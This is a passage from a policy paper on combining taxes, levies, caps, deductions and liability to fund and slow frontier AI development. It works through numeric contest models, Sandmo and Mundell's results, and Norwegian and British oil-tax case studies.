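which is largest when p = k/200. If k is 2,000, the developer chooses a capability of 10 and a 5 per cent chance of an accident. Then a subsidised discovery doubles k to 4,000. If the developer kept capability at 10, the chance would fall to 2.5 per cent. But it can make more money by raising capability to 20, which takes the chance to 10 per cent. Its expected profit doubles from $500 million to $1 billion. If an accident would also cost the public $90 billion, the expected harm to the public doubles from $4.5 billion to $9 billion.

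With full liability, the developer would pay the whole $100 billion cost of an accident. It would choose a capability of only 1 before the discovery and 2 afterwards. The chance of an accident would still double, from 0.05 to 0.1 per cent, but the extra benefit would be worth more than the extra harm. A subsidy for safety research is therefore much safer when developers already have to pay for the harm they cause.

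The size of this rise in risk depends on the formula in the example. The risk would fall if something other than danger, such as a chip shortage, kept the developer from building a more capable system. Nobody has good evidence on which limit holds back frontier developers. A law that blocked more capable models until safety had improved, as Amodei has proposed, would make safety the limit for everyone, and cheaper safety would then speed up development. That would be acceptable if the regulator could measure the improvement accurately. But if developers had learned to game the safety tests, the law would let them build more dangerous systems sooner.

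## How do instruments in a combined package help or hinder one another?

Taxes, caps and deductions change one another's effects, and liability changes the effect of a subsidy for safety research. A levy that slows a race by the right amount on its own can be too weak once a government also taxes profits.

### A levy on racing beside a tax on profits

Suppose again that the winner of the contest between two developers gets a market worth 100 and something worth 20 that the government cannot tax, such as prestige. Without any policy, the developers spend a total of 60. The government wants to cut this to 40 and also raise money. It can use a cash-flow tax on profits and a levy on everything the developers spend on the race. A compute tax would roughly approximate this levy.

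Each developer spends V/(4c), where V is the after-tax prize and c is the after-tax cost of a unit of spending. If the levy, at rate z, is the only instrument, V is 120 and c is 1 + z, so the two developers together spend 60/(1 + z). A levy of 50 per cent cuts the total from 60 to 40.

A 50 per cent cash-flow tax cuts V to 70 and, without a levy, raises total spending to 70. The levy needed to bring spending back to 40 depends on whether developers can deduct it from taxable profit. If they can, c is 0.5 × (1 + z) and total spending is 70/(1 + z), so the levy has to be 75 per cent. If they cannot, c is 0.5 + z and total spending is 35/(0.5 + z), so a levy of 37.5 per cent is enough.

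| Policy | Total spending on the race (goal: 40) | Revenue | Developers' combined gain, including the untaxed 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 50% levy only | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 50% cash-flow tax only | 70 | 15 | 35 |
| Both, with a 50% deductible levy | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Both, with a 50% non-deductible levy | 35 | 50 | 35 |
| Both, with a 75% deductible levy | 40 | 45 | 35 |
| Both, with a 37.5% non-deductible levy | 40 | 45 | 35 |

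The two taxes help each other. Used alone, one would raise 20 and the other 15, but together, at the right rates, they raise 45, because the levy stops developers from using up taxable profit in the race.

The profit tax and the levy hinder each other if the government adds the tax and leaves the levy at 50 per cent. If the levy is deductible, spending settles near 47 and the government misses its goal. Raising the profit tax does not make up the missing revenue, because with the levy fixed at 50 per cent a profit tax can raise at most about 40, at a rate of about 63 per cent. If the levy is not deductible, spending falls to 35, below what the government wanted. The government therefore has to set the two rates together.

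The untaxed, non-monetary 20 causes much of the difficulty. If the developers cared only about money, a deductible levy of 25 per cent would cut spending from 50 to 40 whatever the rate of the cash-flow tax on profits. With the untaxed 20, bringing spending to 40 takes a levy of 50 per cent when there is no profit tax. Under an 80 per cent profit tax, the levy would have to rise to 150 per cent if it were deductible, but fall only to 30 per cent if it were not. This smaller adjustment is a practical reason to make a levy on racing non-deductible.

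Deductibility also affects how much each tax raises. In the package with the 75 per cent levy, the levy raises 30 and the profit tax 15. With the 37.5 per cent levy, these amounts are reversed. If a law reserved the levy for safety research and put the profit tax into the general budget, a technical decision about deductions would halve the research money.

The levy alone costs the developers nothing, because all of its revenue comes from money they would otherwise have spent on the race. In *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, Glazer and Konrad (1999) studied contests of this type and contests in which the highest bidder always wins, and worked out when taxes on profits or on spending can raise revenue without reducing the firms' profits. The result is unusual in public finance and depends on the spending being wasteful, which is only partly true of AI.

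### Separating correction from revenue

In 1975 the Norwegian economist Agnar Sandmo worked out the best set of taxes for a government that needs revenue when one good harms people who do not buy it. He found that the harm changes the formula for the tax on that good but not the formulas for the taxes on other goods. The tax on the harmful good is the sum of an ordinary part, which raises revenue, and a corrective part. Economists call this the additivity property. Without it, a government would have to redesign its whole tax system to deal with AI racing.

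Kopczuk (2003), in *A note on optimal taxation in the presence of externalities*, showed that the result holds for almost any set of other taxes, including an income tax whose rate rises with income. His method has two steps:

1. Put a corrective tax on the harmful good, equal to the harm done by one more unit of it.
2. Treat the price including that tax as the good's true price, subtract the corrective revenue from the amount the government needs, and choose the remaining taxes as if the harm did not exist.

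Suppose the first unit of compute is worth 100 to developers, each further unit is worth 1 less, and each unit does 40 of harm to the public. A corrective tax of 40 reduces compute use from 100 units to 60 and raises 2,400. If the government needs 3,000, it should raise the other 600 from the taxes that do the least damage, and a tax on economic rent is a good candidate. A compute tax could not raise the 3,000 by itself, because its revenue peaks at 2,500. If the government needed only 2,000, it could use the surplus of 400 to cut other taxes.

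Kopczuk warns that the steps are less separate than they look, because officials may not know the right corrective rate until they have solved the whole problem. One reason is that ordinary taxes discourage some useful work, so a dollar of revenue may cost society $1.25. Jacobs and de Mooij (2015) describe the standard argument that a government should then divide the harm by this cost, which in the example reduces the corrective tax from 40 to 32. *Is There a Principle of Targeting in Environmental Taxation?* finds that additivity fails once economists solve for the cost of public funds explicitly. It also fails where a government has one uniform tax on goods and a separate tax on emissions, which is closer to real tax systems.

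Economists have disagreed about whether a corrective tax can bring a second benefit. *Environmental Taxation and the Double Dividend* (Goulder, 1995) reviews the debate about replacing part of the income tax with environmental taxes, which might both improve the environment and make the tax system less costly. A compute tax that paid for lower taxes on wages would appeal to legislators because it seems to offer a similar second benefit. But part of the compute tax would reach customers as higher prices, which would reduce what their wages can buy and cancel some of the benefit of the wage tax cut.

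Sandmo's rule bases the corrective tax on the harm from each unit and does not fix the number of units. A government that wants a particular amount, such as total spending of 40, has to change its levy whenever another tax changes that amount. This is why the levy on racing in the contest had to change when the government added the profit tax, and it does not contradict Sandmo's rule.

Sandmo's rule also requires a tax on the harmful activity itself. Additivity fails in an example Kopczuk cites from Green and Sheshinsky, where two people harm each other by different amounts but the government has to tax both at the same rate. A compute tax has this problem if a careful developer and a careless one pay the same tax per unit. Kopczuk adds that the additivity result may not hold when there is tax avoidance, evasion or administrative costs, all of which matter for a tax on something as hard to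 define as haste.

Tenhunen traces one failure of additivity to a shortage of instruments. In a model where consumers differ in two ways, the corrective tax stays separate as long as the government can treat each group differently. When it has to treat different groups alike, the same taxes on goods must both redistribute income and correct the harm, so the corrective tax is no longer separate.

A profit tax used against racing is in a similar position, because it falls on profits from rushing and profits from careful work alike. *Optimal Taxation with Rent-Seeking* examines people who divide their time between productive work and competing for a share of existing wealth, when the government sees only their total income. The best tax correction is smaller than the harm if the competition mainly harms other competitors, even at incomes earned entirely by competing, and larger than the harm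 if it mainly harms productive workers. For AI, this suggests that a profit tax aimed at racing should be higher if most of the danger falls on the public than if developers mainly take business from one another. But the study concerns people, not companies, and it doesn't include the risk of catastrophe.

### Who should set which rate

Usually no single body sets all the rates. A finance ministry sets the profit tax, and a safety regulator might control a levy or a cap. The economist Robert Mundell worked out when such a division of labour succeeds.

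*The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy* (Mundell, 1962) considers a country that wants full employment without inflation and balanced payments with the rest of the world. It keeps its exchange rate fixed, so it has two instruments, the interest rate and the government's budget surplus. Raising either one reduces spending at home, including spending on imports. A higher interest rate also attracts money from foreign investors.

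Suppose the country has full employment but pays out more abroad than it receives. If the finance ministry raises the budget surplus to correct this, imports fall and payments balance, but people lose their jobs. The central bank then cuts the interest rate to restore employment. Home spending and imports return to where they started, but the lower interest rate has led foreign investors to withdraw money, so the payments deficit is larger than before. Each further round makes it worse. If instead the central bank raises the interest rate to balance payments and the finance ministry cuts taxes to restore employment, the deficit shrinks with each round.

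Mundell's principle of effective market classification is that "policies should be paired with the objectives on which they have the most influence". It complements Tinbergen's rule, which covers whether the right settings exist but not how separate agencies would find them.

In a hypothetical AI example, two taxes both raise revenue and slow the race. Each point of a tax on receipts raises 1 unit of revenue and cuts racing by 0.5 units. Each point of a compute levy raises 0.5 units of revenue and cuts racing by 1 unit. If the goals are 30 units of revenue and a 24-unit cut in racing, 24 points of the receipts tax and 12 points of the levy meet both exactly.

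The table starts with both rates one point away from the solution. In each round, the finance ministry changes its tax until revenue is exactly 30. The safety agency then changes its tax until the cut in racing is exactly 24.

| Round | Receipts tax, set by the finance ministry | Levy, set by the safety agency | Receipts tax, set by the safety agency | Levy, set by the finance ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
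| Start | 23 | 13 | 23 | 13 |
| 1 | 23.5 | 12.3 | 20 | 14 |
| 2 | 23.9 | 12.1 | 8 | 20 |
| 3 | 24.0 | 12.0 | −40 | 44 |

Each round removes three-quarters of the error if the finance ministry controls the receipts tax, but multiplies the error by four if the agencies swap instruments. After the swap, the safety agency is paying the developers a subsidy by the third round, even though every step looks sensible to the agency that takes it.

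Who should control which tax depends on the taxes' relative effects. Each point of tax A raises revenue by a₁ and cuts racing by a₂, and the effects of tax B are b₁ and b₂. If all four are positive, the finance ministry should control tax A when a₁/a₂ is greater than b₁/b₂. Suppose the levy were ten times weaker, raising 0.05 units of revenue and cutting racing by 0.1 units per point. The receipts tax would then cut racing more per point, but the safety agency should still control the levy, because the levy would cut racing more for each unit of revenue it raised.

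Mundell adds that a government can use missed targets to work out how to adjust its instruments, without assigning them to agencies. In the AI example, if revenue is too low and the cut in racing is too large, the receipts tax must be too low and the levy too high. If revenue and the cut in racing are both too small, it is less clear which way to adjust each instrument, and the government needs to know how strong each effect is.

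*Fiscal and Monetary Policy for Internal and External Balance* reports a common criticism of Mundell's analysis, that investors may respond to a higher interest rate by moving money once instead of sending more each year. Developers might likewise respond to an AI levy with a single round of cuts and then resume their earlier rate of growth, so an agency that judged the levy by its first year would set it too low.

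Giving each agency the right instrument does not guarantee a quick result. In the contest between two developers, suppose the levy starts at 50 per cent. Each year the finance ministry adjusts the profit tax to raise 45, or as close to it as possible, and the safety agency then adjusts the levy to bring spending back to 40. If the levy is not deductible, the profit tax goes to 42 per cent, then 49 and 50. If the levy is deductible, the profit tax goes to 63 per cent, then 38, 63 and 39, and takes many more years to settle. Developers could not plan investments around rates that moved so much. A single law setting both rates would avoid the swings, and so would a rule requiring each agency to forecast the other's response.

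### Taxes under a cap

A cap on compute can stop a tax from reducing compute use. With the compute values from the earlier example, suppose the government issues 60 units of tradable allowances. Developers want 100 units when compute is free, so the price of allowances rises to 40 per unit. If the government then adds a tax of 15 per unit, developers still use 60 units. The price of an allowance falls to 25, so a unit of compute still costs them 40 in total.

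The tax has not slowed the race, but it may have raised money. If the developers received their allowances free, the tax collects 900 that they would otherwise have kept. If the government auctioned the allowances, the auction brings in 900 less, so the government gains nothing. Carbon markets have the same problem when governments add other climate policies to a cap.

Voluntary restraint has little effect under such a cap. A developer that postpones a training run can sell the allowances it does not need, and a rival can use them to train sooner, so total compute stays at 60. For the delay to reduce total compute, the government would have to cancel the unused allowances.

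A tax and a cap can still work well together when demand is uncertain. In the earlier example, the first unit was worth 120 in good times and 80 in bad times. With a tax of 30 and a cap of 60, the cap limits the danger in good times by holding developers to 60 units, whereas the tax alone would have let them use 90. In bad times the cap no longer binds, but the tax holds them to 50 units, whereas the cap alone would have let them use 60.

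### Deductions, credits and false reports

Some governments encourage particular kinds of spending by letting companies deduct more than they spent. An extra 100 per cent deduction on $10 million of safety spending would be worth $2.1 million at the American corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, and $5 million at a 50 per cent rate. A government that raised the profit tax from 21 to 50 per cent would therefore more than double its safety subsidy, even if it only meant to collect more revenue.

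If a developer can deduct $10 million of safety spending twice, the work costs it $5.8 million after tax at a 21 per cent rate and nothing at 50 per cent. Above 50 per cent, it would make money by spending more, even on useless work. A legislature that wants to tax rent heavily should therefore not use extra deductions to pay for safety.

Like an ordinary tax credit, the deduction gives nothing at once to a developer with no taxable profit.

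A profit tax would also change the effect of a $2.5 million tax credit on the same $10 million of spending, even though the credit's dollar value is fixed. After the ordinary deduction, the spending costs the developer $7.9 million at a 21 per cent tax rate and $5 million at 50 per cent. The credit covers about a third of that cost at the lower rate and half at the higher rate.

Deductibility rules can also make penalties stronger. In the earlier example of a safety-conditional levy, complying was cheaper than cheating only if inspectors caught more than 60 per cent of cheats. A 50 per cent cash-flow tax would halve the cost of meeting the standard to $100 million and the cost of cheating to $10 million, because firms could deduct both. If the levy were not deductible, it would still cost $300 million, and inspectors would need to catch only a little over 30 per cent of cheats.

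Some combinations of instruments reduce the gain from false reports. A developer that overstates its spending by $1 saves 50 cents under a 50 per cent cash-flow tax. If it also owes a 37.5 per cent non-deductible levy on the spending it reports, it saves only 12.5 cents. Other combinations increase that gain. If the government charges the same levy on capability research and gives a 25 per cent credit for safety research, a developer gains 62.5 cents for each dollar of capability research that it relabels as safety.

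Accurate measurement becomes more valuable as more instruments rely on it. Cremer and Gahvari (2002) treat monitoring as part of the best environmental policy, alongside taxes. Inspectors who can count a developer's chips and check how it uses them would support a compute tax, a cap and a subsidy for safety research. But if a developer learned to deceive those inspectors, all three would fail.

Instruments can also close each other's loopholes. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on buying access to other companies' AI models could encourage businesses to develop their own. They suggest an additional tax on data centres, which would also cover internal development. A tax on rented computing time has a similar gap, because large firms can avoid it by building their own data centres. Faivre and Cen also warn against taxing environmental harm that a green tax already covers. Together, the two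 taxes could exceed the damage, even if each rate looked reasonable.

### How a compute tax can raise profits

A compute tax may drive out weaker developers and leave the survivors more profitable. A small change to the contest shows how.

Suppose developers care only about a market worth 100, and each has to spend 10 on compute to train a model good enough to compete. With n developers, each expects to gain 100/n² from the contest before paying this entry cost. With three developers, each gains about 11, which covers the 10. With four, each would gain only about 6, so the fourth developer stays out.

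A 50 per cent levy on compute and other race spending raises the entry cost to 15. Three developers can no longer cover it, so one leaves. The remaining two gain 25 each.

| | No levy | 50% levy |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 3 | 2 |
| Total spending, including entry costs but not the levy | 97 | 53 |
| Developers' combined profit | 3 | 20 |
| Revenue from the levy | 0 | 27 |
| Additional revenue from a 50% cash-flow tax | 2 | 10 |

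The levy has cut race spending by almost half and multiplied the developers' combined profit by six. About half of the fall in spending comes from the levy itself and half from the third developer's exit. The levy has also created rent for a rent tax to collect. Without the levy, a rent tax would have raised almost nothing, because competition had used up the rent.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race with fewer rivals is safer, but customers of the two surviving firms would probably pay higher prices and have less choice. Faivre and Cen suggest rent taxes to recapture gains from concentration, but these taxes don't restore competition. A government that adopted a compute tax might therefore need its competition authority to watch the market more closely, which would make competition a fourth policy target.

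The government could exempt small developers from the levy to keep them in the market. In the example, the third developer would then stay and the race would slow less. That developer would also have cheaper compute than its larger rivals, and could use the advantage to catch up.

### When a government depends on AI revenue

A corrective tax that works reduces the activity it falls on, and therefore its own revenue. In the contest, a finance ministry that based its forecast for a 50 per cent levy on the original spending of 60 would budget for 30, but it would collect 20 because the levy would cut spending to 40. If the levy paid for public services, the ministry would have to find the other 10 elsewhere.

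The shortfall can tempt a government to set the wrong rate. Suppose each unit of compute causes 80 of harm instead of 40. The corrective tax is then 80, which leaves 20 units in use and raises 1,600. A tax of 50 would raise 2,500, the most possible, but would leave 50 units in use. A government that relied on the revenue would have a reason to prefer the lower rate, and developers would support it.

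Taxing AI profits gives the government a more general interest in the industry's growth. Suppose a 40 per cent rent tax raises $20 billion a year, and regulators are considering a six-month delay to the next generation of models that would cost the treasury $5 billion this year. Ministers would have to fill that gap in the budget immediately, while the benefit would be a lower chance of an accident that might never have happened. The delay could still be the right decision, but it would face powerful opposition inside the government.

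A government that depends on AI revenue also has more to lose from an accident that destroys public trust in the industry. A tax on AI profits adds to the pressure for rapid growth, but a government without one can still favour such growth for the sake of jobs, investment or military strength.

Faivre and Cen worry about corporate influence. AI firms have money and technical expertise, while the workers and communities who might benefit from a tax are numerous and poorly organised. The firms can press for narrow tax bases, exemptions and credits, and Faivre and Cen cite evidence that companies that lobby more tend to pay lower effective tax rates. A combined package gives firms more provisions to bargain over. A company might accept a higher profit tax in exchange for a weaker levy on racing, which would keep revenue the same but remove most of the safety benefit.

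Governments can reduce the dependence by putting the revenue into an investment fund and spending a steady amount from it each year, so that a delay to one generation of models does not force immediate cuts. They could also leave decisions about pace to an agency whose budget does not depend on AI sales. Faivre and Cen note that fees on tobacco companies help pay for US tobacco regulation, and propose similar funding for AI oversight. Such a fee would be safest as a fixed annual amount, because an agency that received a share of each company's revenue would lose money whenever it slowed a company down.

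It also makes sense to match each need with a source of money that changes as the need does. A levy on racing could pay for inspections, since both its revenue and the need for inspections would fall as racing declined. Schools need a steady income however fast AI develops, so a tax with a broader base suits them better.

### The effect of each instrument on each target

The table gives the likely direction of each instrument's effect when a government uses it alone. Several entries depend on things nobody has measured, such as how much developers value winning for its own sake.

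| Instrument | Revenue | Pace of the race | Spending on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-flow tax on profits | High if rents are large | No change if developers want only money; faster if they also value something untaxed | Little change, unless accidents would cause developers losses that they cannot deduct |
| Tax on receipts with no deductions | High | Slower | Lower, because safety work becomes more expensive relative to its rewards |
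| Compute tax | Moderate, and lower if developers cut back a lot | Slower, unless training moves abroad | Lower, unless safety compute is exempt |
| Cap on compute | Moderate if the government auctions allowances; none if it gives them away | Slower, but less so as training becomes more efficient | Lower, unless safety compute is exempt |
| Waiting period for new models | None, and it delays receipts from profit taxes | Slower | More time for safety work, but no requirement to do it |
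| Token tax | Moderate | Slightly slower | Little change |
| Subsidy for safety research | Costs money | Little change, or faster if safety was holding developers back | Higher |
| Safety-conditional levy | Low if most developers meet the standard | Slightly slower if meeting the standard takes time | Higher, unless developers can cheat on the test |
| Liability for harm | None | Slower if developers expect to pay | Higher for precautions, but not enough for research that rivals can copy |

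## What happened when oil and climate policy combined such instruments?

Norway has taxed offshore oil and gas profits heavily for half a century. It also decides where companies may drill, charges for their emissions and regulates their safety. Britain, which shares the North Sea with Norway, added one large levy on oil profits in 2022 and then tried to use it for several purposes.

| Norway's target | Instrument | Main settings | Result |
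|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Special tax on petroleum profits | 78 per cent, including ordinary company tax | NOK 343 billion in tax for 2025 |
| Lower emissions | Carbon tax, on top of EU allowances | NOK 944 per tonne in 2025 | Emissions 4.1 million tonnes lower than in 2015, but a third higher than in 1990 |
| Moderate pace | Licences, and approval of each field | Licensing rounds since 1965 | Output peaked at about 2.5 times the limit set in 1974 |
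| Safety | Separate regulator since 2004 | Power to fine companies and stop operations | No fatal accidents offshore in 2025, but a growing maintenance backlog |

### Norway's tax on petroleum profits

Norwegian oil companies pay the ordinary company tax of 22 per cent and a special tax of 71.8 per cent. They deduct the ordinary tax before they calculate the special one. On 100 kroner of profit, they pay 22 and then 71.8 per cent of the remaining 78, which is 56, so the total is 78. (A dollar was worth about 9 kroner in 2026.)

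The special tax has been a cash-flow tax since 2022, according to *The petroleum tax system* on the official website Norwegian Petroleum. When a company invests 100 kroner, its special tax falls by 71.8 kroner immediately. Deductions from its ordinary tax, spread over six years, save it another 6.2 kroner. The state therefore bears 78 per cent of the cost, the same share it takes of the income. If a company makes a loss, the state pays it the special-tax value of that loss the following year. This is close to the neutral design Brown described.

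Norway's high petroleum tax rate has not stopped companies investing. Offshore Engineer's *Norway's 2025 Oil Output Climbs to Highest Level Since 2009* (2026) reports that output recovered to its highest level in 16 years, and Offshore Energy gives an official estimate of NOK 283 billion for petroleum investment in 2026. Oil prices and geology also affect output and investment, so these figures are consistent with a neutral tax but do not prove that the tax is neutral.

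Norway temporarily abandoned neutrality in 2020, when oil prices collapsed during the pandemic. Parliament let companies deduct 124 per cent of new investment from income subject to the 56 per cent special tax. Together with relief from the ordinary tax, this was worth about 91 kroner for every 100 invested, while the state took 78 of every 100 earned. Some projects that would lose money before tax could therefore make money after it. The relief also covered later spending on fields whose plans reached the government before 2023, which gave companies a reason to submit plans sooner.

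The Norwegian state invests in petroleum as well as taxing it. It holds direct stakes in many fields, paying its share of the costs and receiving its share of the income, and it owns 67 per cent of the oil company Equinor. Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* put the state's expected net income from petroleum in 2025 at NOK 656 billion, about two-fifths of it from these holdings.

Norway's petroleum income varies a lot. In *Instalment Tax 2026*, the Norwegian Tax Administration expects petroleum tax of NOK 417 billion for 2026, up from 343 billion for 2025. The money goes into a national investment fund, and a fiscal rule guides how much the government spends from it. The same arrangement would make a government less dependent on each year's AI profits.

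### The carbon tax on top of the profit tax

Norway introduced its carbon tax in 1991. In 2025, offshore companies paid NOK 944 per tonne of carbon dioxide from burning gas, and the rate for 2026 is NOK 1,098, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *Emissions to air*. Most of their emissions also require allowances from the EU's carbon market, which Norway joined in 2008. An allowance cost about NOK 880 on average in 2025, so a tonne covered by both the tax and the market cost roughly NOK 1,825.

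Oil companies deduct the carbon tax from their taxable profits, so after the 78 per cent profit tax, emitting a tonne costs them only about NOK 400. But they also deduct the cost of cutting emissions. Equipment that costs NOK 1,500 for each tonne of emissions avoided costs them NOK 330 after tax, so buying it is still cheaper than emitting. An oil company gains nothing untaxed by burning more gas, so the profit tax does not weaken the carbon tax. In the AI contest, a deductible levy was less effective because the winner also gained prestige that the government could not tax.

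The carbon tax adds little to Norway's revenue. Companies owed about NOK 9 billion in carbon tax for 2025, but deducting it reduced their other taxes by about 7 billion. The carbon tax is meant to reduce emissions, and the government relies on the profit tax for revenue.

Annual emissions from Norway's petroleum sector have fallen by 4.1 million tonnes since 2015 while production has stayed roughly stable, according to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Emissions to air*. The main cause was replacing gas turbines on platforms with electricity from the mainland. The Directorate, which advises the government on petroleum, gives rising carbon costs as one reason for the growth in these projects since 2020. The total cost of emitting a tonne rose from about NOK 860 in 2020 to 1,860 in 2025, after adjusting for inflation.

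The longer record is less impressive. Statistics Norway's *Emissions to air* (2026) reports that oil and gas extraction emitted 10.9 million tonnes in 2025, 32.6 per cent more than in 1990. The industry grew substantially over that period, and a carbon tax reduces emissions per barrel more readily than the number of barrels. Nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the tax.

Other rules also contributed. In 2011, the Norwegian government's *Objective and summary*, part of a white paper on petroleum, required companies to evaluate power from shore for new fields and major modifications. The Sleipner West field has stored carbon dioxide under the seabed since 1996, at most a million tonnes a year. The operator had to remove the carbon dioxide anyway because buyers would not accept it, and the carbon tax gave the operator a reason not to release it.

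### Why Norway could not hold the pace down

Norwegian politicians wanted slow development because they feared that oil would take workers and investment from the rest of the economy. In 1974 they defined a moderate pace as 375 to 675 million barrels of oil and gas a year. Output peaked in 2004 at 1,662 million barrels, according to Draugen Industriminne's *Political management of Norway's oil sector* (2018), a history of the Draugen oil field. (It prints the peak figure in tonnes, which must be a slip.)

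According to the industry association Offshore Norge, parliament at first controlled the pace by opening the seabed gradually and offering only a few areas in each licensing round. In the 1980s the government also tried to control investment. It considered a limit of NOK 25 billion a year, and in 1987 it proposed a "queue system" that would let it postpone approved or planned fields to stay within that limit.

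The policies conflicted. After the oil price fell in 1986, the government cut taxes to keep companies exploring, but a year later it worried that development was too fast. Shell was then seeking approval for the Draugen field and lobbied hard against the queue. Its former head of communication recalled that the field's strong economics, "not least for the government", helped Shell win. The region also wanted the jobs. Apart from a small delay to the Brage field, the government never used the queue, and by 1992 investment was more than twice the limit.

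In a later dispute over the Draugen field, the state could raise its share from 50 to at least 65 per cent if planned output exceeded 100,000 barrels a day. The ministry recommended 110,000 barrels, and the companies lobbied against it. Parliament approved 90,000, but the state and its oil company still obtained 65 per cent.

In 1994 the government concluded that licensing was the best way to manage activity, because direct intervention could raise costs and discourage investment. By then it saw the pace of activity as largely outside its control. An AI regulator that could postpone individual training runs would face similar pressure not to intervene, because each run would have a strong commercial case and the treasury might share in its profits.

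Norway still controls access, but it no longer wants a slow pace. Norwegian Petroleum's *The Petroleum Act and the licensing system* describes yearly licensing rounds, introduced in 2003, that encourage companies to develop small fields before nearby pipelines and platforms close. The 2026 round added 70 areas, according to the Norwegian government's *Announcement of APA 2026*.

### A separate safety regulator

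In 1980 the *Alexander L. Kielland*, a floating platform where offshore workers lived, capsized, killing 123 people. Several agencies supervised offshore safety at the time, and in 1985 the government put the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate in charge of coordinating them. The Directorate also advised the government on developing oil and gas.

In 2004 the government moved its safety staff to a new agency, now the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, or Havtil. The split changed less than it may seem, because the safety staff already formed their own division and answered to the labour ministry. Havtil can now fine companies and shut down operations, but it reports to the Ministry of Energy, which also awards licences.

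Havtil recorded no fatal accidents offshore in 2025, though a worker died at the Mongstad plant on land. There were 34 offshore incidents that could have become major accidents, and the number has been stable since 2013. But the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed platforms nearly doubled in a year, and over 40 per cent of workers thought poor maintenance had made their workplaces less safe. Norway's profit tax does little about this because the state bears the same share of maintenance costs, 78 per cent, as it does of other costs.

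These results show that a regulator can find a safety problem that tax returns would not reveal. They are not enough to conclude that splitting the agencies improved safety, because companies, unions and regulators were all changing their methods over the same period.

### Britain's single levy

In May 2022, after energy prices soared, Britain introduced the Energy Profits Levy to help pay for support with household bills. Oil companies already paid permanent taxes of 40 per cent on their profits. To encourage investment, the government let companies deduct more than they invested from the profits subject to the levy, and it later gave a larger deduction for spending on cutting emissions.

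The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces Britain's official forecasts, lists the changes in rates. The table adds the changes in deductions. The amounts of relief are calculated for the levy and the permanent taxes combined, assuming that a company has enough taxable profit to use every deduction.

| From | Levy rate | Total tax rate | Extra deduction for investment | Extra deduction for cutting emissions | Tax relief on £100 of investment | Tax relief on £100 spent cutting emissions |
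|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 25% | 65% | 80% | 80% | £91.25 | £91.25 |
| January 2023 | 35% | 75% | 29% | 80% | £91.40 | £109.25 |
| November 2024 | 38% | 78% | None | 66% | £84.25 | £109.33 |

In 2022, £100 of investment reduced the levy by 25 per cent of £180, or £45, and the permanent taxes by £46.25. When the government raised the levy to 35 per cent, the same extra deduction would have pushed the relief above £109, so it had to cut that deduction from 80 to 29 per cent to keep the relief where it was. In 2024 it cut the deduction for reducing emissions from 80 to 66 per cent for the same reason. A Treasury answer in Parallel Parliament's *Energy* (2025) confirms the 2024 changes and gives the £84.25 figure.

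The tax relief for cutting emissions was worth more than the work cost, so a company with enough profits could spend £100 on equipment that achieved nothing and still gain about £9. The same could happen with extra deductions for AI safety research, which is harder to check than electrical equipment on an oil platform.

Britain's total tax rate is now the same as Norway's, but the incentives are different. Under the 2022 rules, a company kept £35 of every £100 it earned and bore £8.75 of every £100 it invested, so an investment could break even by earning back a quarter of its cost, as long as the tax rates did not change. Under the 2024 rules, it has to earn back about 72 per cent. Britain also makes companies carry their losses forward, whereas Norway refunds most of the tax value of losses.

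Companies could not rely on the rules staying the same. The levy was due to end in December 2025, but governments postponed the end date to March 2028, then 2029 and then 2030. It may end sooner if oil and gas prices both stay low for six months.

The levy has raised much less than the government expected. A Treasury statement in Veolia's *HMT* forecast almost £26 billion by March 2028. By April 2026 the levy had raised £12 billion, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a minister's letter. A sharp fall in gas prices after 2022 explains much of the gap, and generous deductions and falling production also reduced revenue. RSM UK's *Energy profit levy revenues show year-on-year decrease despite oil price hikes* reports that receipts fell from £928 million in July 2025 to £762 million in July 2026, even though oil prices had risen.

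The OBR expected the 2024 changes to cut investment by about a quarter over the following years. Industry groups say the levy is speeding up the North Sea's decline. Britain's fields are older than Norway's and would be declining under any tax, so the difference between the two countries' output does not measure the levy's effect.

A permanent levy will replace the UK's Energy Profits Levy from 2030, or earlier if prices fall far enough. The UK government (2026) plans to take 35 per cent of revenue above price thresholds that rise with inflation. The oil threshold for 2026–27 is $90 a barrel, according to energy-pedia's *UK* (2026). If oil sold for $110, the levy would be $7 a barrel, whatever the barrel cost to produce. Companies will find this easier to predict, but it will burden high-cost fields more than a tax on rent would.

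Britain's public finances also depend on decisions about new fields. Lyon (2026) reported in *Healey's Budget prices in wave of fresh North Sea drilling* that the October 2026 Budget assumed approval of more than a billion barrels of oil and gas from new discoveries. If ministers refuse those approvals, their forecast will have a gap.

Britain and Norway both have separate safety, licensing and carbon-market rules for their platforms, but they differ in how much they have tried to do with their profit taxes. Norway largely keeps its tax neutral and uses other instruments to influence companies. In Britain, every change to the rate of its profit levy also changed the subsidy for investment and for cutting emissions.

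### Pollution and copied knowledge

Climate economists have studied two problems much like the two causes of safety underinvestment: pollution that harms other people, and clean inventions that competitors copy. In *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (2005), Adam Jaffe, Richard Newell and Robert Stavins argued that the problems make each other worse. If pollution is free, few customers want cleaner technology, so inventors have even less reason to develop it. They therefore recommended combining policies that reduce emissions with policies that support new technology. They admitted that governments often manage technology policy badly, and advised them to try different approaches and measure the results.

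In *Environmental and Technology Policies for Climate Mitigation*, Carolyn Fischer and Newell (2008) used a numerical model of American electricity generation in which fossil-fuel and renewable generators operate over two periods. In the first period, renewable companies can lower their future costs through research and experience, but their competitors benefit from part of what they learn. Fischer and Newell calculated the lowest cost of reaching the same emissions cut with each policy alone. The table ranks the policies approximately, from cheapest to most expensive, and gives the main weakness of each.

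| Rank | Single policy | What it fails to encourage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Price on emissions | Enough research that competitors can copy |
| 2 | Limit on emissions per unit of electricity | Enough saving of electricity |
| 3 | Tax on fossil-fuel power | Switching from coal to gas |
| 4 | Minimum share of renewable power | Switching from coal to gas |
| 5 | Subsidy for renewable power | Saving electricity, because it becomes cheaper |
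| 6 | Subsidy for research | Any cut before better technology is ready |

Combining an emissions price with subsidies for research and learning cost significantly less than any of the six policies alone. The ranking could change with different cost assumptions or a different target.

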